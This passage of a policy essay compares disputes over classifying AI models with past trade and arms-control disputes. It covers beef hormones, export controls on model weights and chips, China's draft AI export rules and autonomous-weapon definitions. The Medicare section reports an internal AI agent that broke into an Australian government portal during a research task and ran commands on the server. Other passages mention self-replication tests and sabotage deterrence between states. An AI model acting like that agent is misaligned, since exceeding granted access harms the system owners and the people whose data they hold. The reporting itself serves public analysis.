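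It then took the case to the new WTO. A panel ruled against the ban in 1997, and the Appellate Body upheld the main finding in 1998. According to USTR's *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)*, a country has broad discretion to choose its level of protection but must base its measures on a risk assessment, and the ban was not rationally related to the assessments the EU had carried out. The ruling left the EU free to carry out a better assessment.

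The EU commissioned 17 studies but missed the May 1999 deadline, and in July the United States imposed 100% duties on products including Roquefort cheese, truffles and Dijon mustard. The US duties left out British goods because Britain supported lifting the ban.

The two sides then argued about what counted as a risk assessment. EU scientists concluded that one hormone, estradiol-17β, was carcinogenic, and that they could not quantify the risk from the other five. In 2003 the EU made the ban on estradiol permanent and the other bans provisional. American officials replied that the studies contained nothing new and ignored a scientific consensus that the meat was safe. In October 2008 the Appellate Body allowed the United States to keep its tariffs and the EU to keep its ban.

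After nearly ten years of these tariffs, the two governments reached a settlement in May 2009 that did not address the scientific question. The EU opened a duty-free quota for beef from cattle raised without the hormones, initially 20,000 tonnes a year and later 45,000, and the United States phased out the tariffs. But other exporters, including Australia and Uruguay, filled much of the quota, and in 2016 the American beef industry asked for the tariffs to be restored. A second agreement, in force since January 2020, reserves a share of the quota for the United States, rising over seven years to 35,000 of the 45,000 tonnes. The United States kept its WTO authorisation to retaliate, according to USTR's *Determination Not To Reinstate Action* (2019).

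The EU still judges meat partly by how farmers produce it. In September 2026 it suspended imports of Brazilian beef and other animal products over the use of antibiotics in livestock, according to ABC News' *European Union halts imports of Brazilian goods including beef* (2026).

### How much trade was lost?

WTO members can retaliate only up to the value of the trade they have lost, so arbitrators had to calculate how much trade the beef ban had blocked. Their decision in the American case, the WTO's *European Communities* (1999), describes how they estimated what exporters would have sold without the ban, and at what price, then subtracted what they actually sold. An existing tariff quota of 11,500 tonnes limited the possible sales of high-quality beef. Arbitrators also handled a parallel Canadian claim, and the European Commission's *WT/DS48* gives the final figures for both countries.

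| Complainant | Annual loss it claimed | EU's maximum estimate | Authorised retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $202 million | $53.3 million | $116.8 million |
| Canada | C$75 million | C$3.5 million | C$11.3 million |

The parties' figures were far apart because nobody could observe the trade that the ban prevented. The United States even included sales it would have made through marketing campaigns that exporters never ran. When the 1998 ruling came out, the Los Angeles Times' *WTO Says No Reason to Ban Treated Beef* reported that it could be worth $250 million in exports, more than twice what the arbitrators later allowed.

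The settlement may have been worth more to American farmers than the retaliatory tariffs on cheese and mustard, which brought them no sales. USTR valued the full quota at about $420 million a year, compared with about $150 million for the duty-free beef farmers were already selling to the EU. But the extra $270 million is revenue, not profit, and raising cattle without hormones costs more.

The losses from the crop moratorium are less certain. The usual American estimate was about $300 million a year in lost maize exports, but arbitrators never tested it because the two sides suspended the arbitration. When Chile asked to join the consultations in 2003, it pointed out that a country whose exports are in effect banned has no current trade to measure and can only cite what it expected to sell.

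### How well the comparison fits AI

AI laws also classify by product and by process. Training compute is part of how a developer made a model, while a capability test examines the finished product. The US and EU don't divide as they did over genetically modified crops, since California relies on compute while the EU's class formally depends on capability. Gene editing shows the risk of relying on process alone, because a new technique can give much the same product a different legal status. Distillation could likewise change the legal status of a similar AI model where the law relies on a compute threshold.

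The disputes also suggest that a trade ruling on AI would not settle whether a model is dangerous. A panel would probably rule on a narrower procedural question, and the model would be obsolete by the time it did. The United States would have a weaker case than it had over crops and beef. It won those disputes largely because the SPS Agreement requires a scientific risk assessment. That agreement does not cover the dangers for which governments regulate AI models, such as hacking, and the WTO's general rules on goods and services do not require such an assessment.

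If the beef dispute is a guide, retaliation is unlikely to make the EU abandon a class that its public supports. A settlement might instead give American companies easier access for products that already meet European rules. That could work for AI in high-risk uses such as hiring, where a company can build a separate European version. This approach would be harder to apply to systemic-risk models, because extra safeguards do not take a model out of that class.

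Crops are easier to inspect than AI. They arrive as physical goods, and a laboratory can usually detect a gene from another species in a shipment of maize. Customers can use an AI model hosted in another country without anything passing through customs. Someone who has only the finished model can count its parameters but not the operations used to train it, so regulators have to rely on the developer's records. The difference is smaller for gene-edited crops, because their regulators also have to rely on developers' records.

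The largest difference from the AI dispute is that nobody regarded the crops or the beef as weapons. The exporting countries wanted to sell as much as they could, and the WTO's remedies are designed to open the importer's market. In June 2026 the exporting country kept Fable 5 from foreign customers, and European governments wanted access restored. The Americans and Europeans could also argue over published studies of hormones, whereas the United States now measures the hacking ability of AI models with a classified test. A foreign government that disagreed with the result would have no evidence to examine.

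## When a classification is a national security decision

Once a government treats an AI system as a matter of national security, most of the arguments against it in a trade dispute become much weaker. WTO rules on goods and services let a member do what it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests, and the United States maintains that no panel may question that judgement. The governments involved then have to settle the dispute themselves, and they may not succeed.

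Classifying AI as a national security matter can cause friction when one state controls the export of something another treats as ordinary trade, or when foreigners cannot examine a powerful model that might be able to harm them. Both have happened. A more serious forecast is that a state will decide a rival's AI project is about to give that rival a decisive advantage, and will sabotage the project before it does. No publicly known attack on an AI project has had this motive.

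### Control lists

A control list is a government's list of goods, software and technology that cannot be exported without a licence, or at all. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added to its list the weights of closed AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes the controls as worldwide. According to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, they were meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies that accepted security conditions.

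The rule exempted models whose weights anyone could download. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, because withholding it would achieve little when foreigners could download something better.

Companies never had to comply with the requirements for this class. Most of the rule's duties were due to begin on 15 May 2025, but that month, after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The entry for model weights stayed on the list, unenforced, until 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Commerce Department still had a published class for model weights in June, when it restricted Fable 5 by private letter instead. Now it has none, so a foreign government cannot tell from the list which American models might be restricted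 next.

The rule that removed the entry also added a control on renting chips. American restrictions already stopped most shipments of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese developer could use the same chips over the internet in a data centre outside China. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to close this route, and calls the hardware "super intelligence (SI) chips". An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The same applies if the data centre's owner later changes its use. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

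"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 working with 16-bit numbers scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach 12 million. Running at half their peak speed, 760 chips would take about ten months to perform 10^25 operations and more than eight years to perform 10^26. A Chinese developer could therefore rent enough chips at one site to reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk (10^25) without triggering the rule, but reaching California's threshold (10^26) would take too long to be useful.

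The rule also affects countries that are not its main target. Citing the risk that chips will be diverted to China, BIS now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying American-headquartered companies there. A Malaysian data-centre company may therefore need a licence when a qualifying American competitor in Malaysia does not. European governments had a similar complaint in June, when access to Fable 5 depended on nationality.

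Some data centres may also face trouble over past business. BIS (2026) said in guidance of 31 May that chips for Chinese-headquartered companies had needed a licence all along, because that requirement predated the unenforced rule. Morrison Foerster calls some of the new rule's statements about past arrangements contestable.

China's draft of 16 October 2026 would add 40 technologies to its export catalogue, 14 of them prohibited and 26 restricted, including the 23 in AI. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article from the Chinese magazine 南风窗, sets out the criteria. A model's core technology is restricted if it meets any one of three conditions:

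- training compute of at least 10^26 operations
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- capability among the top ten in the world

The draft also prohibits the export of models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data". It sets separate thresholds for AI agents based on what they can do, such as breaking a job into 20 or more steps with a 90% success rate on each, or choosing correctly among at least 200 software tools. Many commercial agents probably meet these thresholds already. The draft also bans exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code.

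| Measure | What it controls | Threshold | Open models | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rule, January 2025 | Weights of closed models | More than 10^26 FLOP | Exempt | Never enforced, and removed in November 2026 |
| US rule, November 2026 | Chips for data centres serving Chinese companies | About 760 H100 chips | Not covered | In force |
| China's draft, October 2026 | Models, agents, computing clusters and information processing | For models, 10^26 FLOP, 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten place | Exempt once public | Registration required until a final list |

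The top-ten condition is unusual because a developer can leave the class without changing its model if competitors release better ones. The controls also exempt public technology. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is in the top ten despite having only 1.6 trillion parameters, but it is exempt because anyone can already download it. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 has more than 2 trillion parameters and is closed, so 荣 expects the controls to apply to it. Exempting the open model makes more sense if China wants developers abroad to build on its open models, as well as to keep dangerous capabilities from foreigners.

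China's commerce ministry told the state news agency Xinhua that a company seeking to publish a restricted model for the first time would get an automatic licence, approved almost as soon as it applies. The ministry also promised easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has promoted. A country's access to Chinese AI could therefore depend partly on whether it joins that organisation.

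The proposed sale of Manus had already shown how differently two countries can classify the same deal. Manus, a start-up that developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December, the American company Meta announced that it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Meta saw this as an ordinary acquisition, but Chinese authorities regarded it as a loss of Chinese technology and prohibited it in April 2026. Manus abandoned the deal in August. The notice from China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), now requires companies to register before ownership or control of a listed technology passes from a Chinese party to a foreign one.

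Both governments present their own controls as routine security measures. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports the ministry spokesperson's denial that the draft targets any country. In the same article, the trade scholar Cui Fan accuses unnamed countries of restricting Chinese research. Five days after publishing the draft, the ministry protested against American measures, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

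### Models that other countries cannot examine

A developer can also restrict a model without a government order. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could repair their software before attackers had anything comparable. Epoch AI, a research group, later reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit security flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much the model improved on finding them in practice.

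Anthropic's decision is easy to defend on security grounds, because each additional user makes theft or misuse of the model more likely. Countries without access still benefit when an organisation with access fixes a flaw in software that everybody uses. They benefit much less if the flaw is in a system of their own, such as a national tax portal, because organisations with access might never examine it.

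They also have to rely on the developer's account of what the model can do. The EU's cybersecurity agency did not begin testing a Mythos model until September, and even outsiders with access may struggle to measure a model's abilities. METR, a non-profit evaluator, rates models by the length of the tasks they can finish at least half the time, measured by how long those tasks take a human. In May it estimated an early version of Mythos Preview at about 17 hours, but warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, as Bello recounts.

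Other governments have reacted in two ways. One is to ask for a shared warning system, as Finland and Norway did in a call backed by leaders of 29 countries. The other is to seek similar models and limit access to them. AsiaOne reported that Mythos worried Beijing and prompted Chinese companies to seek their own versions. By July, Chinese authorities had talked with companies including Alibaba and ByteDance about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

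*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, predicted that American allies would increasingly be "left out of the loop" as leading developers became more secretive. It blamed most of this on American policy towards China. But Anthropic would have had reason to withhold a model with Mythos's abilities even without any rivalry, so better relations with China would solve only part of the problem.

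### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an unreleased American model broke into an Australian government system. The most detailed account, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

OpenAI had assigned an internal AI agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then, between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Australian time, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

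OpenAI's security team later explained that the model had found a way to run commands on the server through its public interface without a password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or kept lasting access. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese likewise said that no personal information was "believed to have been accessed at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Medicare holds data on more than 27 million people, so the agent could have done far more harm in another part of the system.

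The news took three months to reach the prime minister's office:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI documents the breach after reviewing billions of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | Staff notice the email, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |
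| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it |
| 23 September | Albanese describes the breach at the United Nations in New York |

OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. It took nearly two months to identify the breach and almost another month to report it, which it did by writing to an address for tip-offs from the public. Australian officials then lost more than a week. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) also reported possible compromises of three other government systems.

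OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force to prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). The Australian government set up its own task force and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

### Product fault, crime or act of a state?

The answer to VicNews' *An OpenAI agent hacked Medicare. Will anyone be held responsible?* (2026) depends on how the law classifies the breach. Different classifications would require Australia to prove different things against different defendants, even though the facts would be the same.

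If the breach was a product fault, the main issue is whether OpenAI built or supervised the agent badly, and the usual remedy is compensation. Product-liability law fits poorly because OpenAI had not sold this agent to anyone. Services Australia would probably have to sue for negligence and prove a loss, such as the cost of investigating the breach and repairing the portal. Other countries have different rules. For products sold from 9 December 2026, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product and does not require proof of carelessness, but a government agency could not use it because only individuals can claim.

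*Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (Information Age, 2026) reports that experts prefer to treat the breach as a crime. Australia's Criminal Code punishes people who intentionally access restricted data when they know they have no authority to do so. Prosecutors cannot charge the AI agent, because it is not a legal person, so they would need to show that OpenAI or its staff intended the access. That could be hard if all anyone asked for was research on medical spending.

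The Code holds a company responsible for what its employees, agents and officers do within their authority, but an "agent" here is a person who acts for the company, not a program. A prosecutor might have a stronger case under another provision, which says a company can be guilty if its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. Running hacking-capable agents on the open internet without the usual safeguards would be relevant evidence. Australian law covers hacking from abroad if the result occurs in Australia. But Australia might need the United States to extradite an OpenAI employee to put them on trial, which would make the case a matter between governments.

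The United States itself would be responsible only in narrower circumstances. Under the usual rules of state responsibility, a government is responsible for a private company's act if the company was following its instructions or under its direction or control, or if the government later adopts the act as its own. No public evidence suggests that any of these happened. Australia could also argue that the United States knowingly let its territory be used to harm another country, but it would have to show that American officials knew about the agent. Governments disagree about whether breaking into another state's computers without damaging anything violates its sovereignty. If Australia overcame these obstacles, it could demand reparation from the United States and, in principle, take proportionate countermeasures.

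Albanese treated the breach as the company's responsibility and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure. This was a natural response from an ally that had received an explanation. If a government had discovered the intrusion itself, on a military server and coming from a rival's territory, it would have had much more reason to suspect the rival state.

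### Sabotage as deterrence

The best-known argument that states will attack each other's AI projects is *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect states to deter one another from racing to superintelligence and call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM).

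According to the argument, a state that built superintelligence first might be able to dominate every other state if it kept control of it, and would put everyone in danger if it didn't. A rival therefore has a strong reason to stop the project either way. It also has the means, because advanced AI depends on large data centres that other countries can find. The rival could start with spying, go on to covert sabotage of a training run, and as a last resort bomb the data centre or its power supply. A government that foresees this should decide not to race.

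In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack. This threat is to act before the other side finishes building something, so the state making it has to judge how close a project is to a decisive stage, which is a problem of classification.

Critics object that states do not agree on what separates a destabilising project from an ordinary one. The disagreement over which stage GPT-5 had reached supports their objection. Tests of specific dangers can also conflict. Bello reports that researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai found in 2024 that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a "red line" by copying themselves. Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had.

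Even a fairly accurate intelligence service would raise many false alarms if destabilising projects were rare. Suppose it assesses 1,000 foreign projects, of which 20 are destabilising. It correctly identifies 90% of those, or 18, but wrongly flags 10% of the 980 ordinary projects, or 98. Only about 16% of the 116 flagged projects are destabilising, so a government that attacked all of them would mostly hit ordinary ones. It could demand stronger evidence before acting, but then it would miss more of the destabilising projects.

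*Superintelligence Strategy* anticipates part of this problem. It recommends that states tell each other which projects they would sabotage and how they would escalate, and that they allow inspections. Later in 2025, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue, roughly, that deterrence can work without an exact line, and that states can make the line clearer by focusing on AI that takes over AI research and repeatedly improves itself.

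This answer is reasonable for the early steps, since a state that hacks a training run by mistake causes expensive but minor disruption. It is less reassuring about bombing a data centre. Developers could also cross the proposed line gradually, because they already use AI for part of their research. To tell whether they had crossed it, a rival would need to know how much of that research still depended on people, and developers do it in private. In a paper that Bello cites, Yoshua Bengio and co-authors warn that companies could automate AI research "without external visibility".

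In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) are mainly concerned with visibility. They argue that mutual sabotage keeps development slow only if states can see and disrupt each other's projects. They think states can probably do both while training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change. Leading laboratories would also need security that keeps out terrorists but not a rival state's spies. They rate the danger of war under such an arrangement as high. They would prefer an international agreement with the power to halt development, which gives them a reason to judge mutual sabotage unstable.

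An essay in the Cairo Review focuses more on what leaders believe about AI than on what laboratories have built. It argues that uncertainty near AGI could lead either side to consider cyber or physical attacks on data centres. It adds that Beijing might also move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced AI chips, if it thought American companies were about to succeed. It argues that American chip controls increase the risk because China could interpret them as preparation for winning a race. The essay offers no evidence that Chinese leaders are thinking this way, and expresses doubt that they have worked through the implications.

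China and the United States have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for discussing incidents, AsiaOne reports. In an incident like the Medicare breach, the US government could use the channel to explain that a company's agent had acted without government orders. But it would first have to know about the agent, and OpenAI itself took almost eight weeks to find out.

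## Arms-control disputes over what counts as a weapon

Arms-control agreements depend on legal classes as much as AI laws do, and governments have argued about those classes for more than fifty years. Disagreements over definitions have usually given existing rivals something specific to accuse each other of, and have rarely turned countries into enemies. Some agreements have handled these disagreements much better than others.

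### India's "peaceful" nuclear explosion

On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion". Governments already recognised this category. The United States and the Soviet Union had both tried using nuclear explosions to dig craters and release natural gas, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 promised other countries the benefits of the technology. But the treaty, which India had not joined, also barred countries without nuclear weapons from making any "nuclear explosive devices", because a device built to dig a harbour could also be used to destroy a city.

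The plutonium, however, came from a research reactor that Canada had provided and that used American heavy water, and India had promised its suppliers that it would use both only for peaceful purposes. The agreements did not settle whether a nuclear explosion could be peaceful. The United States in 1970 and Canada in 1971 told India that they thought it could not, but India disagreed.

Canada cut off nuclear cooperation after the test. In 1975 seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London, and they became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Under the guidelines they published in 1978, a buyer of listed nuclear items must promise not to use them for any nuclear explosive device, so the suppliers no longer distinguished between peaceful and military explosions.

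The vague wording gave India a legal argument for using the plutonium, but it was not why India wanted a bomb. China had defeated India in a war in 1962 and tested its own bomb two years later. Raja Ramanna, who led the work on India's 1974 device, admitted in 1997 that it had been a bomb. Under a stricter promise, India would have had to break its word openly or find another source of plutonium, which might have delayed the test.

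### The Backfire bomber

SALT II, a Soviet-American treaty of 1979, limited each side to a total of 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, with the limit later falling to 2,250. The treaty settled which existing aircraft were heavy bombers by naming them, including the American B-52 and the Soviet Tupolev-95. But the two sides disagreed over whether a newer Soviet aircraft, the Tu-22M, which NATO called the Backfire, also counted as one.

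Soviet officials said the Backfire was a medium-range bomber for use around Europe and at sea. American critics said it could reach the United States if it refuelled in the air, or if its crew flew one way and landed in Cuba. Both descriptions could be accurate, because an aircraft's range depends on its load, its altitude and whether it has to return to base. The Soviet Union would have had to scrap another launcher or bomber for every Backfire that counted, because the 2,504 it had declared were already over the limit.

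The two governments left the Backfire bomber out of the treaty and dealt with it separately. At the Vienna summit in June 1979, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, gave President Carter a written statement promising not to give the aircraft intercontinental range, including by refuelling it in the air, and not to increase its production rate. Brezhnev confirmed that the rate was 30 a year. Carter replied that the United States considered these promises essential to the treaty. At that rate, the Soviet Union could add just under 200 Backfires before the treaty expired at the end of 1985. The United States therefore had limits on the aircraft's numbers and range, although the two sides had not agreed on what kind of bomber it was.

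SALT II also dealt with aircraft that looked like heavy bombers but did other jobs, such as refuelling. These aircraft stayed outside the limit only if they had "functionally related observable differences", meaning physical features that affected what they could do and that the other side could see by satellite. The United States later added a curved fairing to the wings of B-52s that carried cruise missiles, so that Soviet analysts could count them. Either side could raise doubts privately in a standing commission the two countries had set up in 1972.

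American senators attacked the Backfire arrangement, but the treaty failed to win ratification mainly because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. Both governments still kept roughly to its limits until 1986. They dealt with the Backfire through another side statement to the 1991 START treaty, with Moscow promising to keep no more than 300 of the bombers in its air force and 200 in its navy. The side statements kept the dispute over the bomber from blocking either agreement.

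An agreement on AI could copy the side statements more easily than the visible features, because a satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show which model is running inside.

### A missile and the 500 km limit

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles under it, and inspectors from each side had checked the other's compliance. The treaty did not ban missiles with the same ranges on ships or aircraft, so it allowed either country to test a missile meant for a ship from a fixed launcher on land, at any range.

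In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. In 2018 Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, said Russia had first flown the missile well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, and then less than 500 km from a mobile one. Each kind of test could look legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile with a banned range.

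Russia denied this. In January 2019 it showed foreign officers and journalists what it said was the missile's launch canister, and gave the missile's range as 480 km. The United States and its main allies did not attend, because you can't tell how far a missile can fly by looking at its canister.

Russia's counter-charges were more about definitions. The treaty described a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that relies on aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and an armed drone such as the American Reaper fits that description. Washington answered that a drone returns and can be reused. Russia also objected to American missile-defence launchers in Romania, because ships use the same type to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. Washington said the land-based launchers lacked the equipment and software to fire Tomahawks.

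The treaty ended on 2 August 2019, after the United States withdrew. Sixteen days later the US military fired a ground-launched Tomahawk from a launcher of this type. Russian officials treated the test as confirmation that the launchers in Romania could have done the same, although it did not prove this.

A better definition would probably not have saved the treaty. Both governments agreed that the limit was 500 km but disagreed about how far one missile could fly. Inspections had ended in 2001, as planned, so no inspector could check. The treaty's standing commission met about the dispute in 2016 and 2017 without resolving it, while Washington kept much of its evidence secret. Some American officials also wanted to leave because the treaty did not bind China. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that about 95% of China's missiles would break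 the treaty if China were a party.

### When is a drone a missile?

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which now has 35 member countries, has limited missile exports since 1987. Its strictest class, Category I, covers missiles and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. As the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* explains, members must apply a "strong presumption of denial" to such exports. The founders chose 500 kg because a simple nuclear warhead weighs roughly that much.

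They were mainly worried about missiles. Military drones spread years later, and The Jerusalem Post reports that governments considered them covered too. A Reaper can carry about 1,700 kg and fly much further than 300 km, so it belonged in the same class as a large cruise missile.

The members can change the classes only by consensus, and they did not reach one on an American proposal to relax the rule for slower drones. In July 2020 the Trump administration acted alone, announcing that it would treat selected Category I drones with a top speed below 800 km/h as Category II, which has no presumption of denial, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*. The threshold falls between the speeds of a Reaper drone, which flies at less than 500 km/h, and a Tomahawk cruise missile, which flies at almost 900. The Biden administration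 kept this policy.

In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. Al-Monitor (2025) reports that this opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 Reaper drones. A favourable classification does not guarantee a sale, though. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* cites a Reuters report that the United States had not been selling or donating large drones to Ukraine because it feared that enemies would capture the technology.

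For years, the United States denied that armed drones were cruise missiles under the INF Treaty while applying missile export rules to them under the MTCR. This was defensible because the two agreements had different purposes. A future AI system could likewise count as a weapon under one agreement and an ordinary product under another.

The definition itself did more to cause trouble here than in the other four older disputes. It held up sales to friendly countries that Washington wanted to arm, while China, which is not a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), sold armed drones in the Gulf. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the 2025 change "welcome, overdue, and wholly insufficient" and argues for more radical reform.

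The change caused little conflict because the regime is not a treaty and each member applies it through national law. But it set a precedent that Russia, also a member, could follow by reinterpreting the classes for a system it wants to sell. A compute threshold for AI could become outdated in the same way, and if changing it required every country's consent, the most powerful members might reinterpret it instead.

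### What is a nuclear explosion?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The second half of that phrase rules out peaceful nuclear explosions, which India had claimed its test was. But the treaty does not define "nuclear explosion".

Negotiators left the definition out on purpose. The nuclear powers first wanted to exempt very small explosions, but their proposed limits ranged from about two kilograms of TNT equivalent to more than a hundred tonnes. They eventually agreed to exempt nothing, and worried that a list of forbidden experiments would imply that anything unlisted was allowed.

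The United States reads the ban as a "zero-yield" standard, under which a country may use conventional explosives to compress plutonium as long as it does not start a self-sustaining chain reaction. Russia and China say they also accept a complete ban. But a forbidden test that releases a tiny amount of nuclear energy in a sealed underground chamber looks almost exactly like a permitted one. The treaty's worldwide monitoring network can reliably detect explosions of about 500 tonnes and above.

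It has therefore been easy to make accusations that are hard to disprove. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield standard. In the autumn of 2025 President Trump said that Russia and China were testing secretly, and ordered American tests "on an equal basis". In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of carrying out a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and trying to muffle the seismic signal. China denied it. The organisation that runs the monitoring network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, on the day of the alleged test, but they were too weak for it to determine the cause.

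An exact definition would not have shown what happened that day. On-site inspections might have, but the treaty allows them only once it is in force, and it still needs ratification by nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. These three were also already competing over nuclear weapons when the accusations were made, so their rivalry seems a better explanation for the accusations than the missing definition.

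The treaty does reduce honest mistakes by asking countries to report chemical explosions of 300 tonnes or more, such as large mining blasts, so that others do not take them for nuclear tests. Developers could report large training runs for a similar reason. Neither kind of report would do much to catch a government that was cheating.

### Defining an autonomous weapon

Governments have discussed "lethal autonomous weapon systems" in Geneva for 13 years, under a treaty called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Broadly, these are weapons that find and attack targets by themselves, but states have wanted very different definitions.

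*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) cites an American definition that covers any system able to find, choose and attack targets with lethal force without further action by its operator. Critics call this too broad because it might include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles.

China's definition is much narrower. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposes a ban on weapons that have all five of these characteristics:

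- enough explosive or other means to kill
- no human intervention or control during the entire task
- no way to stop the weapon once it has started
- killing regardless of conditions, situations or targets
- learning that expands its abilities beyond what people expected

China's proposed ban on autonomous weapons would restrict armies very little, because it covers weapons that people could not stop, which few commanders would want. China had listed the same defining features for this class in 2018, according to the forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons*. An armed drone that hunts for tanks by itself would be "acceptable" as long as people could suspend it at any time and it complied with the laws of war. China wanted each country to decide for itself how to regulate these acceptable weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues object that thresholds in China's definition, such as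 the one on learning, exclude most weapons that armies already use or will have soon. Canada questioned the definition's emphasis on killing because it could leave room for non-lethal weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*.

Narrow definitions can also let a government appear to support a ban without giving anything up. China's motives are not public, and its paper also gives the more respectable reason that a general ban could weaken countries' legitimate defences.

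By the last week of the expert group's mandate, the remaining differences were over a few phrases. In the debate of 31 August, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Russia wanted the definition to cover only attacks that cause death, and China wanted it limited to weapons designed to kill people. France had already pointed out that the laws of war contain no definition of lethality, and Switzerland later warned that a test based on design would draw attention away from what a weapon can do.

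Delegates also argued over who chooses the target. The chair's draft definition excluded a weapon if the people carrying out an attack had picked the "specific target or specific group of targets". Suppose a commander sends out a drone to destroy any tank it finds over a wide area. Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross feared that "tanks" might count as a specific group, so the definition would miss the kind of weapon that had prompted the talks. Brazil was concerned that even if the commander picks one particular target, a drone that circles for hours or days may attack after the situation on the ground has changed.

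Some delegates doubted that more drafting would help. Ireland called it futile to seek a watertight definition before negotiations had begun, according to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session.

The group adopted a text by consensus on 4 September. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the definition covers weapons and technological components that work together and can find, choose and attack a target "in a way that results in loss of life", without a human operator stepping in. It combines the reference to death that Russia and China wanted with the capability-based test that their opponents wanted.

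According to a United Nations transcript, the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, also read out how the group understood the text. Classification depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of its original purpose. A "specific group" means something like a particular formation that the attackers have identified, and a weapon that chooses its own targets from a whole category is still autonomous. The drone sent after any tank it finds would therefore be covered, but the same drone sent after one identified column would not. Like Brezhnev's statement on the Backfire, this one settled a point that the text left open. Türkiye then recorded its own understanding that the text created no new legal obligations and should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

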